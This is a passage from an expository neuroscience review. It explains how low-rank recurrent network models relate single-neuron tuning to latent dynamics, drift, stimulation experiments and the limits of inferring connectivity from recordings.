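The tuning functions were diverse and often nonlinear, and replacing them with straight lines made the fit significantly worse. Together they traced a curve with two branches, one for each choice. The curve's first three principal components accounted for 56%, 27% and 5% of the variance.

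Low-rank networks with monotonic units can produce this diversity because the decision variable is a position along a bent path. Genkin and colleagues demonstrated this with a rank-two network. It starts each trial in a state of low activity and moves to one of two stable points. In an idealised version, κ₁ grows on the way to one choice and κ₂ on the way to the other:

κ₁ = max(0, x), κ₂ = max(0, −x)

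A unit with embedding weights (1, −1) then receives the current x and has a monotonic tuning curve. A unit with weights (1, 1) receives |x|, so it becomes more active as the decision progresses, whichever choice is made. A unit with weights (−1, −1) is most active before the decision. One decision variable is therefore compatible with two latent variables in this embedding map, because the number of variables is the intrinsic dimension of the path in the model with free tuning functions, but the linear dimension of the currents in the low-rank network.

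The main weakness of the study is its selection of neurons. The recordings contained 546 units from the first monkey and 450 from the second, but Genkin and colleagues kept only units that fired strongly, had enough trials and had above-median selectivity for the choice. The successful single-neuron fits thus cover about 21% and 15% of the recorded units. Selecting for choice signals makes sense in a study of decision-related activity, but neurons with weak choice signals are the most likely to follow other variables. Some groups may also have been very small, since the minimum was three neurons.

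The task may also limit the number of variables. These neurons respond to the chosen side and not to the colour, so within a trial there may be little else for them to represent. One variable might not be enough if the same neurons had to support several decisions at once.

### Networks that look alike one unit at a time

Showing that these neurons shared a variable required a model of the whole population. Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that recordings of single units could have revealed it. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024) show in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network's connectivity can strongly affect its collective activity without affecting the statistics of single units.

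Their networks are current-based, receive no input and produce irregular activity on their own. The weight matrix is

W = Σ_a D_a (left vector a)(right vector a)ᵀ

where the vectors are random and D_a sets the strength of each rank-one component. In the low-rank networks discussed so far, the number of components stays fixed as the network grows. Here it grows in proportion to the number of units. The effective rank measures how many components dominate, as a fraction of the number of units. It is low if a few values of D_a are much larger than the rest.

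Clark and colleagues showed that, in very large networks, the size and speed of a typical unit's fluctuations depend only on the overall variance of the weights. The dimension of the population activity, measured by the participation ratio, also depends on the effective rank. Two networks can therefore have units with the same typical fluctuations even though one network's activity has a much higher dimension.

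The difference lies in the correlations between units. Suppose two units each receive a fluctuating current of the same size and speed. Telling whether they receive the same current or two independent ones requires recording both units together. Units share more of their input when fewer components dominate the weights.

Real wiring may be closer to these networks than to those with a handful of latent variables. Clark and colleagues analysed the connectivity matrix of 18,028 neurons in the fruit fly's central brain. The participation ratio of its squared singular values was 0.18 times the number of neurons, compared with 0.5 for independent random weights. By their formula, this corresponds to an effective rank of about 0.28 times the number of neurons, or roughly 5,000 components. The fly's wiring is far more structured than random wiring, but no experiment could map a neuron's tuning to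 5,000 latent variables.

This does not contradict the results from premotor cortex. The theory concerns how single units fluctuate over time, not their tuning to a shared variable, and its networks perform no task. A network with thousands of components might still use only a few of them during a simple decision. However, Clark and colleagues warn that recorded activity may be low-dimensional because the tasks are, and choosing between two targets is a very simple task.

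### Mixed tuning across the mouse cortex

Recordings from a richer task and many more areas give a different impression. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice saw an image on one side of a screen and had to turn a wheel to move it to the centre. The image usually appeared on the left in some blocks of trials and on the right in others.

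Posani and colleagues used a regression to predict each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the wheel's speed, whisker movements and licking. This gave each neuron eight numbers, which indicate how strongly it responded to each variable. The regression explained 16% of the variance in activity on average. This figure cannot be compared with those from premotor cortex, because the two studies selected neurons and measured variance differently.

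If a region contains specialised groups of neurons, their profiles should form separate clusters. But any elongated cloud of points can look clustered, so Posani and colleagues compared each region with artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Only three regions were significantly more clustered than the artificial data: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In visual cortex, some clusters reflected the block or whisker movements, while another combined the image's side and contrast with the choice. Clustering was weaker in regions further from the senses, but it reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from across the cortex.

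Other studies have reported more specialised neurons, including cells in the rat prefrontal cortex that respond to confidence and reward, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Liam Paninski, a senior author of the mouse study, suggests that single-electrode experiments can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to many things. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. Stefano Fusi, the other senior author, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions".

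Under the embedding map, we would expect mixed tuning if each unit has several non-zero embedding weights. The comparison with a Gaussian is more informative than counting selective neurons, because a Gaussian cloud of weights remains Gaussian under any linear change of latent variables. If the profiles roughly reflect the embedding weights, most regions resemble networks with a single population.

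This may not conflict with the theory that a network with a single zero-mean Gaussian population can perform only very simple computations, because the clustering test could easily miss the populations in that theory. Two groups with the same average weights but different spreads overlap at the centre, so they don't form separate clusters. The groups might also differ only in their encoding or input weights.

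Posani and colleagues also measured the dimension of the activity. They divided four of the variables (the image's side, its contrast, the block, and whisker movements) into two levels each and averaged the activity for each of the 16 combinations. The participation ratio of these averages was higher in regions further from the senses. In all regions, a linear readout could separate the combinations for more than 90% of the possible ways to divide them into two groups.

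Neurons that only added the effects of the four variables could not have achieved this. There are 65,536 ways to assign 16 combinations to two groups, and thresholding a weighted sum of four two-valued variables can produce only 1,882 of them, or about 3%. With nonlinear mixing, a linear readout can in principle produce every assignment, provided that enough units with varied embedding weights and offsets each apply a tanh to a weighted sum of the same four variables. The result is therefore good evidence for nonlinear tuning, but it doesn't show that the cortex has more than four latent variables. Nor does it show that four are enough, since averages over 16 combinations can't reveal variables that the experimenters left out.

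The regression might find mixed tuning in neurons that all follow one latent variable. In a typical trial, the mouse sees the image, turns the wheel and licks its reward. Suppose a single variable tracks progress through this sequence, and neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves that peak at different points. A neuron with an early peak would seem to respond to the image, one with a late peak to licking, and one with a broad curve to several variables. The eight variables would then describe when each neuron is active rather than what drives it. Progress through the trial can't explain all of the tuning, because the neurons also distinguish left from right and one block from another, but it could make the tuning look more complicated than it is.

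Tatiana Engel, senior author of the premotor study, and Fusi both joined Khosla and colleagues in trying to reconcile such findings. A direct test would be to fit the mouse recordings with shared latent variables and a free tuning function for each neuron, then add latent variables until they no longer improve predictions for neurons left out of the fit. If a few variables were enough, most of the diversity would come from the tuning functions, but if predictions kept improving as more were added, the neurons would differ in which variables they follow.

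## Why a unit's tuning does not show its influence

A unit's tuning curve depends on its embedding weights, but its influence on the latent variables depends on its encoding weights. In a rate-based network, where κ = Er, raising the rate of unit i by δ changes latent variable p by E_pi δ. The embedding weights don't appear in this expression, so a unit's tuning need not match its influence.

In the four-unit example, units 1 and 4 have the same tuning curve, tanh(2κ). But κ = (r₁ + r₂ − r₃)/2, which does not include unit 4. If an experimenter silences unit 4 by holding its rate at zero, κ behaves exactly as before. Silencing unit 1 removes one of three equal contributions to the feedback, and the latent equation becomes

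dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(2κ)

The stable points move from about ±1.49 to about ±0.96. The network can still store one bit, but silencing unit 2 as well would halve the remaining feedback, and κ would then decay to zero from any starting point.

Silencing and stimulating a unit can lead to different conclusions about its influence. Silencing removes the unit's current contribution to κ, which depends on its rate as well as its encoding weights. A unit with a large encoding weight but no embedding weights, input or offset has a rate of zero, so silencing it does nothing, although driving it would move κ. Conversely, a saturated unit can contribute substantially to κ but barely respond to further excitation. In the positive memory, unit 1 has a rate of 0.995, so very strong excitation raises its contribution to κ by only 0.0025, while strong inhibition could lower it by almost 1.

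With several latent variables, a unit can also push the latent state in a different direction from the one that activates it most. On the ring of units described earlier, the unit at angle θ is most active when the latent state points towards θ, but its encoding weights push the state towards an angle 45° further round.

### Disturbances that fade without effect

Even units with encoding weights can change together without affecting κ. If unit 1's rate rises by 0.2 and unit 2's falls by 0.2, the changes cancel in the sum. In general, a disturbance Δ to the rates leaves the latent variables unchanged if EΔ = 0, meaning Δ is orthogonal to the encoding subspace. A network has N − K independent disturbances like this, or three in the example.

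Dinc and colleagues prove that they all fade at the same rate. Compare a disturbed network, with rates r + Δ, to an undisturbed copy with rates r and the same input. Both start with the same κ, and because the latent dynamics are closed, they have the same κ at every later moment. Their units therefore have the same targets:

τ d(r + Δ)/dt = −(r + Δ) + emb(κ, u)

τ dr/dt = −r + emb(κ, u)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

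τ dΔ/dt = −Δ, so Δ(t) = Δ(0) e^(−t/τ)

With τ = 10 ms, less than 1% of the disturbance remains after 50 ms. The proof applies to any embedding map and to both tuned and untuned units, but it holds only under the same conditions as closure, including a common time constant.

Part of the network's ordinary activity is also at right angles to the encoding subspace. When κ is constant, the rates in the four-unit example are tanh(2κ) times (1, 1, −1, 1). The first three entries lie along the encoding direction, and unit 4's activity is at right angles to it. On the ring, all activity beyond the first two principal components is at right angles to the encoding plane, so it has no effect on the latent variables that produce it. Dinc and colleagues argue that some such redundancy is unavoidable, because a nonlinear embedding generally bends the activity out of the encoding subspace.

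Disturbing the network without changing κ is harder in practice than in the algebra, because experimenters usually can't set firing rates directly. In optogenetics, they use light to change the input currents of neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins. Equal and opposite currents need not cause equal and opposite changes in rate. For example, at κ = 0.5, units 1 and 2 both have a target rate of 0.76. An extra current of +0.5 raises unit 1's target to 0.91, and an extra current of −0.5 lowers unit 2's to 0.46. The fall is larger than the rise, so the velocity of κ drops by about 0.08. To keep κ unchanged, the experimenter would have to adjust the currents for each unit's gain.

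### Redundant units in a simulated network

To illustrate the difference between tuning and influence, Dinc and colleagues added 100 redundant units to the 100-unit network they had trained on the two-bit flip-flop. The new units had no encoding or input weights. For each latent variable, a new unit's embedding weight was 1 or −1 with a probability of 10% each, and otherwise 0, so about 20 of the new units were tuned to each bit. The team then added random connections among all 200 units, with weights that had about twice the standard deviation of the structured ones. These connections obscured the structured wiring and let redundant units affect the activity of individual original units.

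The team then tried to switch the network to another memory by stimulating units according to their tuning, as an experimenter might. A 5 ms pulse to the original units switched the memory, but stimulating the redundant units for 100 ms did not. A decoder trained on the redundant units gave the wrong memory during the stimulation, but their activity soon returned to the correct pattern once the stimulation stopped.

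The proof does not cover this network, because its weights are no longer exactly low-rank. A rough calculation suggests why the memory survived anyway. The random weights had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so if 20 redundant units each change their rate by 1, the current into each original unit shifts by about 0.22. As in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's networks, such random shifts mostly cancel in κ. Much stronger random weights would still overwhelm the structured ones.

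The simulation shows how redundant units would behave, but not that networks have them, because the team built them in. In the networks that Dinc and colleagues trained on the three-bit flip-flop, the encoding, embedding and input weights were strongly correlated across units, with coefficients of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97. Some units had encoding and embedding weights close to zero, so they were neither tuned nor influential, but few if any were tuned without being influential. Tuning was therefore quite a good guide to influence in these networks.

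The task is probably part of the reason. Storing a bit requires a large overlap between the encoding and embedding weights, and for weights of a given size, the overlap is largest when the two sets are proportional to each other. Other tasks may favour other arrangements, as the rotating state on the ring does. In the path integrator that Hawes and Nolan studied, loadings on the principal components did not identify the most influential units, so results from the flip-flop may not generalise. Unlike a network trained on a single task, a brain area may also need neurons that transmit its state to other areas, the role that Dinc and colleagues suggest for redundant neurons.

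### When tuning drifts

In several brain areas, the tuning of individual neurons changes over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. If tuning and influence depend on different weights, tuning could change without disturbing the latent dynamics.

Dinc and colleagues model drift as a change in the embedding weights for one latent variable, κ_d, from m to m + Δm, with all encoding weights fixed. For small changes, the velocity of latent variable p then changes by

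(κ_d/τ) × (1/N) Σ_i n_i^(p) γ_i Δm_i

where γ_i is the gain of unit i. Their theorem states that this sum vanishes in an infinitely large network under two assumptions. One is that the weights behave like random draws from a distribution in which averages such as that of n_i m_i are finite. The other is that the drift is unrelated to the encoding weights among units with the same gain:

E[n_i^(p) Δm_i | γ_i] = 0 for every p

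Purely random, zero-mean drift satisfies this condition. Structured drift can violate it even when Δm is orthogonal to the encoding vectors. For example, if the products n_i Δm_i are positive for saturated units and negative for unsaturated ones, their plain sum can be zero while their gain-weighted sum is not. Even when the condition holds, under the theorem the error can still be proportional to the square of the drift.

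The four-unit example shows why the direction of the drift matters. The change Δm = (2, −2, 0, 0) is at right angles to the encoding weights. It doubles the steepness of unit 1's response and removes unit 2's tuning, but κ still grows away from zero at the same rate, and the memory survives with stable points at about ±0.98. A change of the same length directly opposed to the encoding weights, roughly (−1.63, −1.63, 1.63, 0), flattens the tuning curves of units 1 to 3. Every unit keeps its original preference, but the feedback becomes 1.5 tanh(0.37κ), which is too weak to overcome the leak, and the memory disappears.

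In a very large network with a single Gaussian population, random drift could never erase a one-bit memory. The drift widens the spread of the embedding weights without changing their overlap with the encoding weights, so units saturate earlier and the stable points move inwards. In the network with an overlap of 2 described earlier, drift as large as the original embedding weights would move the stable points from ±1.34 to ±0.95. Computations that depend on differences in spread between populations are more fragile. The rank-one network with three stable states needs one population to have much larger embedding weights than the other. Strong enough random drift would make the two populations nearly alike, leaving only the stable state at zero, however many units the network had.

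In a finite network, random drift also overlaps with the encoding weights by chance. This chance overlap is typically of size gs/√N, where g is the standard deviation of the drift and s is that of the encoding weights. A network a hundred times larger therefore has a tenth of the chance overlap.

To measure the effect of size, Dinc and colleagues started with 50 networks of 100 units, trained on the three-bit flip-flop. They built larger networks by copying randomly chosen units with all their weights and scaling down the encoding weights to compensate. They let each network run for a while, changed its embedding weights abruptly, and measured how often it held all three bits correctly once it had settled, where chance was one in eight. The drift strength g ranged from 0.001 to 10, and the largest original embedding weights were around 1.

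Networks with as few as a few hundred units tolerated drift at right angles to the encoding subspace, but only those with a few thousand tolerated fully random drift. Drift within the encoding subspace impaired performance even in networks of 300,000 units. In the two-bit network, which had only 100 units, drift of strength 0.8 at right angles to the encoding subspace moved the four stable points closer to the origin but preserved them all, while drift of strength 0.1 within the subspace eliminated all four.

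Part of this contrast comes from how the team scaled the drift. They drew a random change, kept only the part inside or outside the encoding subspace, and rescaled it to the original size. On average, only K/N of a random change's squared length lies within the encoding subspace. With three latent variables and 300,000 units, rescaling makes the part inside the subspace about 316 times larger than it would be in random drift of the same strength. Drift within the encoding subspace is a worst case, in which every unit's change is coordinated with its encoding weights, so adding units can't average it out. It is an open question whether real drift is coordinated this way.

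The simulated drift also changes the connections in a specific way. Changing m_i alters every connection into unit i in proportion to the sending unit's encoding weight, whereas independent changes to synapses would add a random matrix to the weights. The encoding weights would presumably drift too, though random changes to them should also average out in a large network. Dinc and colleagues applied the drift all at once, but if small random changes accumulated day after day, their total size would grow with the square root of time and eventually exceed what any finite network can tolerate, so a brain would need some way to correct them.

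Drift can also break a decoder while the network works normally. If unit 4's embedding weight changed from 2 to −2, a decoder based on that unit would give the opposite memory, even though κ had not changed. Dinc and colleagues show that a linear decoder restricted to the encoding subspace avoids this problem for small drift that meets the theorem's conditions. Such a decoder may be less accurate at any one time, because it can't use the redundant activity. In simulations, they also estimated the latent variables from only 100 units of a much larger network. These estimates still tolerated drift that was random or orthogonal to the encoding subspace, but less of it than estimates from the whole network.

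### Stimulating neurons in mice

If a brain area works like these networks, only K independent patterns of stimulation should have a lasting effect on what it does, however many dimensions its activity has. Testing this fully would require precise control over thousands of individual neurons. Researchers have so far stimulated much smaller groups, but such experiments can still test whether the neurons best tuned to a variable are also the most influential.

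In *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection* (2025), Hayley Bounds and Hillel Adesnik tested whether the tuning of neurons in the mouse visual cortex predicts their effect on behaviour. The mice had learned to lick a water spout only when tilted lines appeared on a screen, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The researchers identified the neurons that responded to the lines, then activated either those neurons or a random selection using holographic optogenetics, which aims light at chosen cells. Activating the responsive neurons changed behaviour no more than activating random ones. The main predictor of a group's effect on detection was how much it changed activity in the surrounding network.

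The mice could have detected the lines from a plain average of activity in visual cortex or from a sum that gave more weight to responsive neurons. The weighted sum would have been more accurate, but Bounds and Adesnik conclude from comparisons with decoding models that the mice used the plain average. The commentary *How to make a decision?* (Cammarata and Glickfeld, 2025) also emphasises total network activation over the activation of the most sensitive neurons.

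Dinc and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study to support their prediction. The study does show that tuning can be a poor guide to influence, but it doesn't provide evidence of redundant neurons. If other brain areas simply add up all the activity, every neuron has roughly the same weight, so every tuned neuron is also influential. The experiment also tested how activity in visual cortex affects behaviour, whereas encoding weights describe how a network's activity feeds back on itself.

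The result may not extend to other tasks. Summing the neurons' activity is enough to detect a stimulus on the screen, but not to distinguish two stimuli that excite equally many neurons. Marshel and colleagues (2019) found that optogenetic stimulation of mouse cortex could mimic the natural response to a visual stimulus and produce the correct behaviour even without visual input. Tuning might therefore predict influence better when the animal has to tell stimuli apart. The influence of cortical neurons on perception also varies with the animal's state, according to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, so stimulation that has no effect at one moment may affect perception at another.

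*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used a dynamical model to choose which neurons to stimulate in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. Mice can't fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, so the mice being recorded watched other mice fight, which engages many of the same neurons. The model switches between several linear dynamical systems and has a slow dimension, x₁, along an approximate line attractor, and a faster dimension, x₂, at right angles to it.

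After removing the other mice, the team stimulated five neurons with large weights for x₁, using two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Each pulse moved the activity further along the line, and it fell back only partway before the next, until the effect levelled off after the third pulse. Stimulating five x₂ neurons pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned to roughly where it had been. When the team stimulated x₂ neurons after moving the activity along the line, the activity returned to its new position. Stimulating randomly selected neurons with no weight for either dimension had no effect on either. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar result in female mice, where activity returned to the nearest fixed point on a hypothalamic line attractor after brief inhibition.

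x₁ neurons that the light had not targeted also accumulated the effect of successive pulses, so the persistence does not come only from the stimulated cells. When the team stimulated single x₁ neurons, the effect in about 36% of the tested x₁ pairs was stronger than any effect of an x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron. Across eight mice, the strength of these effects correlated closely with how slowly activity decayed along the line (r² = 0.87). None of the stimulation visibly changed the mice's behaviour, so the experiment shows that these neurons affect hypothalamic activity but not that they affect aggression.

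These results are good evidence that only some patterns of stimulation have lasting effects, but they do not separate tuning from influence. The model treats activity as a linear function of its latent variables, and Vinograd and colleagues chose neurons by their weights in that function. The x₁ neurons they stimulated were therefore both tuned to x₁ and influential, while the random neurons were neither. A redundant neuron would be strongly tuned to x₁ but would not move the activity along the line. Some of the five stimulated neurons could have been redundant without anyone noticing, and the 36% figure is compatible with every x₁ neuron having some influence or with a minority having none.

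The return to the line after an x₂ pulse also differs from the decay in Dinc and colleagues' proof. Because x₂ is one of the model's latent variables, the pulse changes κ, and its effect fades through the fast dynamics of x₂. The decay in the proof is that of a disturbance that leaves κ unchanged, which should fade with the time constant of the units.

That time constant may be unusually long in this part of the brain. In Vinograd and colleagues' simulations, networks with ordinary fast synapses and the observed density of connections could not sustain activity for long enough. Networks with synaptic time constants of about 20 seconds could, if they also had strong inhibition. Slow synapses make a line attractor much easier to build because feedback has to cancel less of the leak. For activity to last 100 seconds, feedback must cancel 80% of the leak if the time constant is 20 seconds, but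 99.9% if it is 0.1 seconds. But if slow synapses set the time constant of the whole network, even disturbances that leave κ unchanged would take tens of seconds to fade, and an experimenter who measured too early could mistake them for movement along the line.

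## What activity alone cannot determine

Researchers who infer a network from recordings usually report one set of latent variables and one set of weights, but other sets often fit the same recordings equally well. Some of these are different descriptions of the same network. Others describe networks that have a different mechanism, or that would respond differently to stimulation or further training.

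### Coordinates for the latent variables

As we saw with FacRNN, mixing the latent variables of a low-rank network need not change its weights W = ME. For any invertible K-by-K matrix S, the latent variables κ′ = Sκ describe the same network if

E′ = SE, M′ = MS⁻¹

Since M′κ′ = Mκ, every unit receives the same current, so activity and outputs don't change. With a single latent variable, S is a number. In the four-unit example, S = 2 doubles the encoding weights, halves the embedding weights and moves the stable points from ±1.49 to ±2.98.

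Dinc and colleagues point out that the freedom would be much greater if the encoding could be nonlinear, because any invertible function of κ would then work as well as κ itself. Requiring κ = Er leaves only the matrix S undetermined.

The input currents lead to a similar conclusion. If φ is known and invertible, like tanh, we can compute the currents of a current-based network from its rates. Without input, two descriptions of the same activity must then satisfy Mκ + b = M′κ′ + b′, so κ′ can differ from κ only by multiplication by a matrix and a constant shift. The step units on the earlier ring are an exception because their rates depend on the direction of (κ₁, κ₂) but not on its length, so we cannot determine the length from the rates at any one moment.

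The input also affects what activity can determine. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic et al., 2026) shows that if the input to a low-rank network varies, its latent variables are determined up to a linear transformation. A constant input acts like an offset, so the embedding weights, input weights and offsets can compensate for one another.

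*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings that include stimulation determine the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a shift, even if the recorded signals depend on them nonlinearly. One condition is that different latent states produce different signals. Discarding the channels that stimulation saturates, as the study does with recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, can violate this condition. The result still holds if the data also include periods without stimulation for every set of channels kept.

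Many conclusions don't depend on S. The number of fixed points, their stability and the encoding subspace are the same in all coordinates. The set of redundant units is also the same, because multiplying a column of zeros in E by S gives zeros. But the choice of S can change the distance between two memories and whether a unit counts as selective or mixed.

Dinc and colleagues aligned the latent variables of their flip-flop networks with the outputs to make statements about selectivity meaningful. They took initial encoding and embedding weights from the singular value decomposition of W, sampled 4,000 data points while the network performed the task, and used regression to find the S that best mapped the latent variables onto the outputs. Each latent variable then approximated one stored bit, so a unit's embedding weights showed which bits it responded to. This works well because the network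 has as many outputs as latent variables. With fewer outputs, some latent variables could still mix freely, and the analyst would need another criterion, such as LINT's perpendicular embedding vectors or FacRNN's independent groups.

Alignment helps the observer but isn't necessary for a linear readout. Suppose a downstream unit computes the weighted sum c·κ, which is the same as applying the weights cE to the rates. In the new coordinates, c becomes cS⁻¹ and E becomes SE, so S cancels and the synaptic weights stay the same whichever latent variables the analyst chooses.

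### Mistaking a chain for a line attractor

A change of coordinates never changes the mechanism, but a model fitted to only some of a network's units can get the mechanism wrong. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, demonstrated this with two linear networks that both integrate an input over time. One was a line attractor with symmetric weights. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity drives the next and none sustains itself. A signal takes about Dτ to pass through a chain of D patterns, so the chain has a long memory even though all eigenvalues of its weight matrix are zero. (Extra connections from every pattern to the last one kept the activity approximately low-dimensional.)

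Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear dynamical model with five latent variables. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. In both, the slowest pattern had a time constant more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. An earlier study of the mouse hypothalamus had treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. By that standard both networks have one, but the chain actually does not. A model with five variables cannot represent a long chain, so it can only produce slow activity through feedback that nearly cancels the leak.

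For linear networks driven by independent noise, Qian and colleagues derived the weights that such a fit finds with unlimited data. If R stands for the recorded units, H for the hidden ones and C for the covariance of their activity, we can write their result (without regularisation) as

Ŵ = W_RR + W_RH C_HR C_RR⁻¹

The first term contains the true weights among the recorded units. The second assigns the influence of the hidden units to recorded units whose activity is correlated with theirs.

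The effect appears with only two units. Suppose the only connection is from unit 1 to unit 2, with excitatory weight w, and both units receive independent noise of equal strength. If we record only unit 2, the formula gives it a connection to itself with weight w²/(w² + 2). For w = 4 this is 0.89, and unit 2 appears to have a time constant of 9τ, although the circuit contains no feedback. The input from unit 1 makes unit 2's fluctuations larger than its own noise alone would, and a one-unit model can reproduce this only with self-excitation.

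The error is much less harmful if the weights are symmetric. The fitted eigenvalues then stay within the range of the true ones, so the fit can't produce a pattern slower than any in the network. A true line attractor still looks like one in a small sample of its units, though the fit may underestimate its time constant.

Low-rank networks, however, are often far from symmetric. Qian and colleagues simulated some whose encoding and embedding vectors were strong but orthogonal, so that all eigenvalues of the weight matrix were zero. Models fitted to 5% of the units had a false line attractor for a rank-two network and a false plane attractor for a rank-three one. With tanh units, the fitted models had limit cycles or stable fixed points that the original networks did not have. Several other common fitting methods also produced the wrong attractors, and adding units to the model to represent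 the unobserved ones did not solve the problem.

These networks were chosen to be difficult, and nobody knows how common such cases are in the brain. But researchers often choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains a given share of the variance, and this makes the error more likely. For both integrators, that number would be two at most.

Qian and colleagues recommend testing a suspected attractor by perturbing the activity directly, as Vinograd and colleagues later did in the hypothalamus, but they don't say how precisely the stimulation would have to target particular patterns to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. In principle, the effect of a perturbation along a line attractor should last equally long wherever on the line it starts, whereas in a chain the effect should last longer if the perturbation affects an early pattern than a late one.

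### Recording enough units for slow dynamics

Even when the fitted mechanism is right, a sample of units gives an imprecise estimate of slow dynamics. Dinc and colleagues analysed this in a simple model of a one-bit memory. Near the unstable state at κ = 0, the latent variable grows exponentially, and the error in the estimated growth rate follows

error ∝ τ_latent / √N_obs

Here τ_latent is the time scale of the latent variable and N_obs is the number of recorded units, which must be a small fraction of the total. A variable ten times slower therefore requires a hundred times as many recorded units for the same accuracy. The error falls faster than this once the recording includes most of the network.

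This probably has the same explanation as the number of units needed to produce slow dynamics, since a sample of units only approximates the feedback. Reading out the current value of κ is much easier. Dinc and colleagues cite evidence that a few thousand neurons can be enough for nearly optimal linear decoding, but suggest that predicting activity over seconds may require access to millions.

### False connections in fully recorded networks

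Recording every unit would remove these two problems but would not guarantee the right weights. Das and Fiete (2020) found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that the inferred connections are biased however much data there is, even with access to every neuron, according to the Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020).

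The typical error is to find connections that don't exist. For example, if unit A excites unit B and B excites unit C, the activity of A and C will be correlated. A perfect model would explain this correlation through B. If the model's equations differ from those of the real network, B won't fully explain the correlation, and fitting the model will add a direct connection between A and C to account for the rest. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes such a mismatch as inevitable in practice. The resulting errors are worst in strongly recurrent networks because so many of their units are correlated.

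Das and Fiete's remedy is to suppress the network's activity with a simple input and then analyse the data recorded shortly afterwards. This presumably helps because signals have not yet had time to circulate and create indirect correlations. The input can suppress large groups of neurons together, so the method doesn't require technology to control individual cells.

When a model estimates a neuron's tuning and its connections at the same time, it can be hard to tell whether the neuron responds to a stimulus directly or is driven by other neurons that respond to it. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that this ambiguity shifts the estimates in a consistent direction instead of making them more variable. Repeating the experiment could therefore give the same wrong answer each time. Selecting which parameters to include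 before estimating their values reduced the errors.

Inputs from outside the recorded area allow even more models to fit the same activity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to recordings from motor cortex and inferred both the external inputs and the recurrent connections. The model fit about equally well across a wide range of recurrent connection strengths, from strong connections to none at all, in which case the inputs produced all of the dynamics.

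Anatomical data can rule out some of these alternatives. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this in a simulated zebrafish, where the true connections are known. One group of neurons depended on input from another, but an unconstrained model mostly attributed the first group's activity to false connections within that group. A second model received a map of which connections existed between the two groups, without their strengths. It recovered the signs of these connections and the pattern of their strengths.

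### Networks that differ only when they learn

Different weights can also produce exactly the same behaviour. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, work this out for a linear, current-based network of rank one with one input u and one output y. It has four vectors of weights: a for the input, m for the embedding, n for the encoding and w for the output. With τ = 1, its equations are

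dx/dt = −x + (1/N) m (n·x) + a u

y = (1/N) w·x

If the network starts at rest, its currents are always a combination of a and m, which we can write as x = κ_a a + κ_m m. With σ_nm for the overlap of n and m, and so on, substitution gives

dκ_a/dt = −κ_a + u

dκ_m/dt = −κ_m + σ_na κ_a + σ_nm κ_m

y = σ_wa κ_a + σ_wm κ_m

Only four overlaps appear, so a 500-unit network with 2,000 trainable weights has just four numbers that affect its output. Ger and Barak trained such a network to respond to a brief pulse with an output of e^(−0.2t). The network's actual response is

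(σ_wa − q) e^(−t) + q e^(−(1 − σ_nm)t), with q = σ_wm σ_na/σ_nm

This matches the target if σ_nm = 0.8, σ_wa = 1 and σ_wm σ_na = 0.8. The individual values of σ_wm and σ_na don't matter, because rescaling κ_m multiplies one and divides the other by the same factor.

Training depends on more than these four numbers. Gradient descent changes all four vectors, and each overlap then changes at a rate that depends on the vectors' lengths and their other overlaps. For example,

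dσ_nm/ds = −(1/N) [(|m|² + |n|²) g_nm + σ_am g_na + σ_wn g_wm]

where s is training time, g_nm is the derivative of the loss with respect to σ_nm (and similarly for the others), and |m|² is the average squared embedding weight. The equations for all four overlaps introduce six new quantities: σ_am, σ_wn, |a|², |m|², |n|² and |w|². Ger and Barak call the original four overlaps loss-visible and these six loss-invisible. Together, the ten follow a closed system of equations, which exactly predicted the loss of the full network during training.

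In the four-unit example, raising the embedding weight of the redundant unit, unit 4, from 2 to 6 leaves the latent variable κ and the overlap σ_nm unchanged because the unit's encoding weight is zero. But the larger embedding weight can still affect learning. It raises |m|² + |n|² from 7 to 15, so near κ = 0, where tanh is almost linear, training can change the overlap about twice as fast. The extra speed comes from unit 4, because gradient descent changes its encoding weight in proportion to its embedding weight. A redundant unit can therefore start to influence the latent variable as soon as training resumes.

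To demonstrate the general effect, Ger and Barak built two networks with identical visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Both networks gave the same output, even with noise added to the input. When training on the filter task began, their outputs diverged. One network's loss plateaued before falling further, while the other's fell without a plateau. Ger and Barak suggest that experimenters could use learning to detect differences in connectivity without stimulating the brain.

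They also describe the activity of the two networks before training as indistinguishable. That is true of the latent variables but not of every unit, because the average squared current is

|a|² κ_a² + |m|² κ_m² + 2σ_am κ_a κ_m

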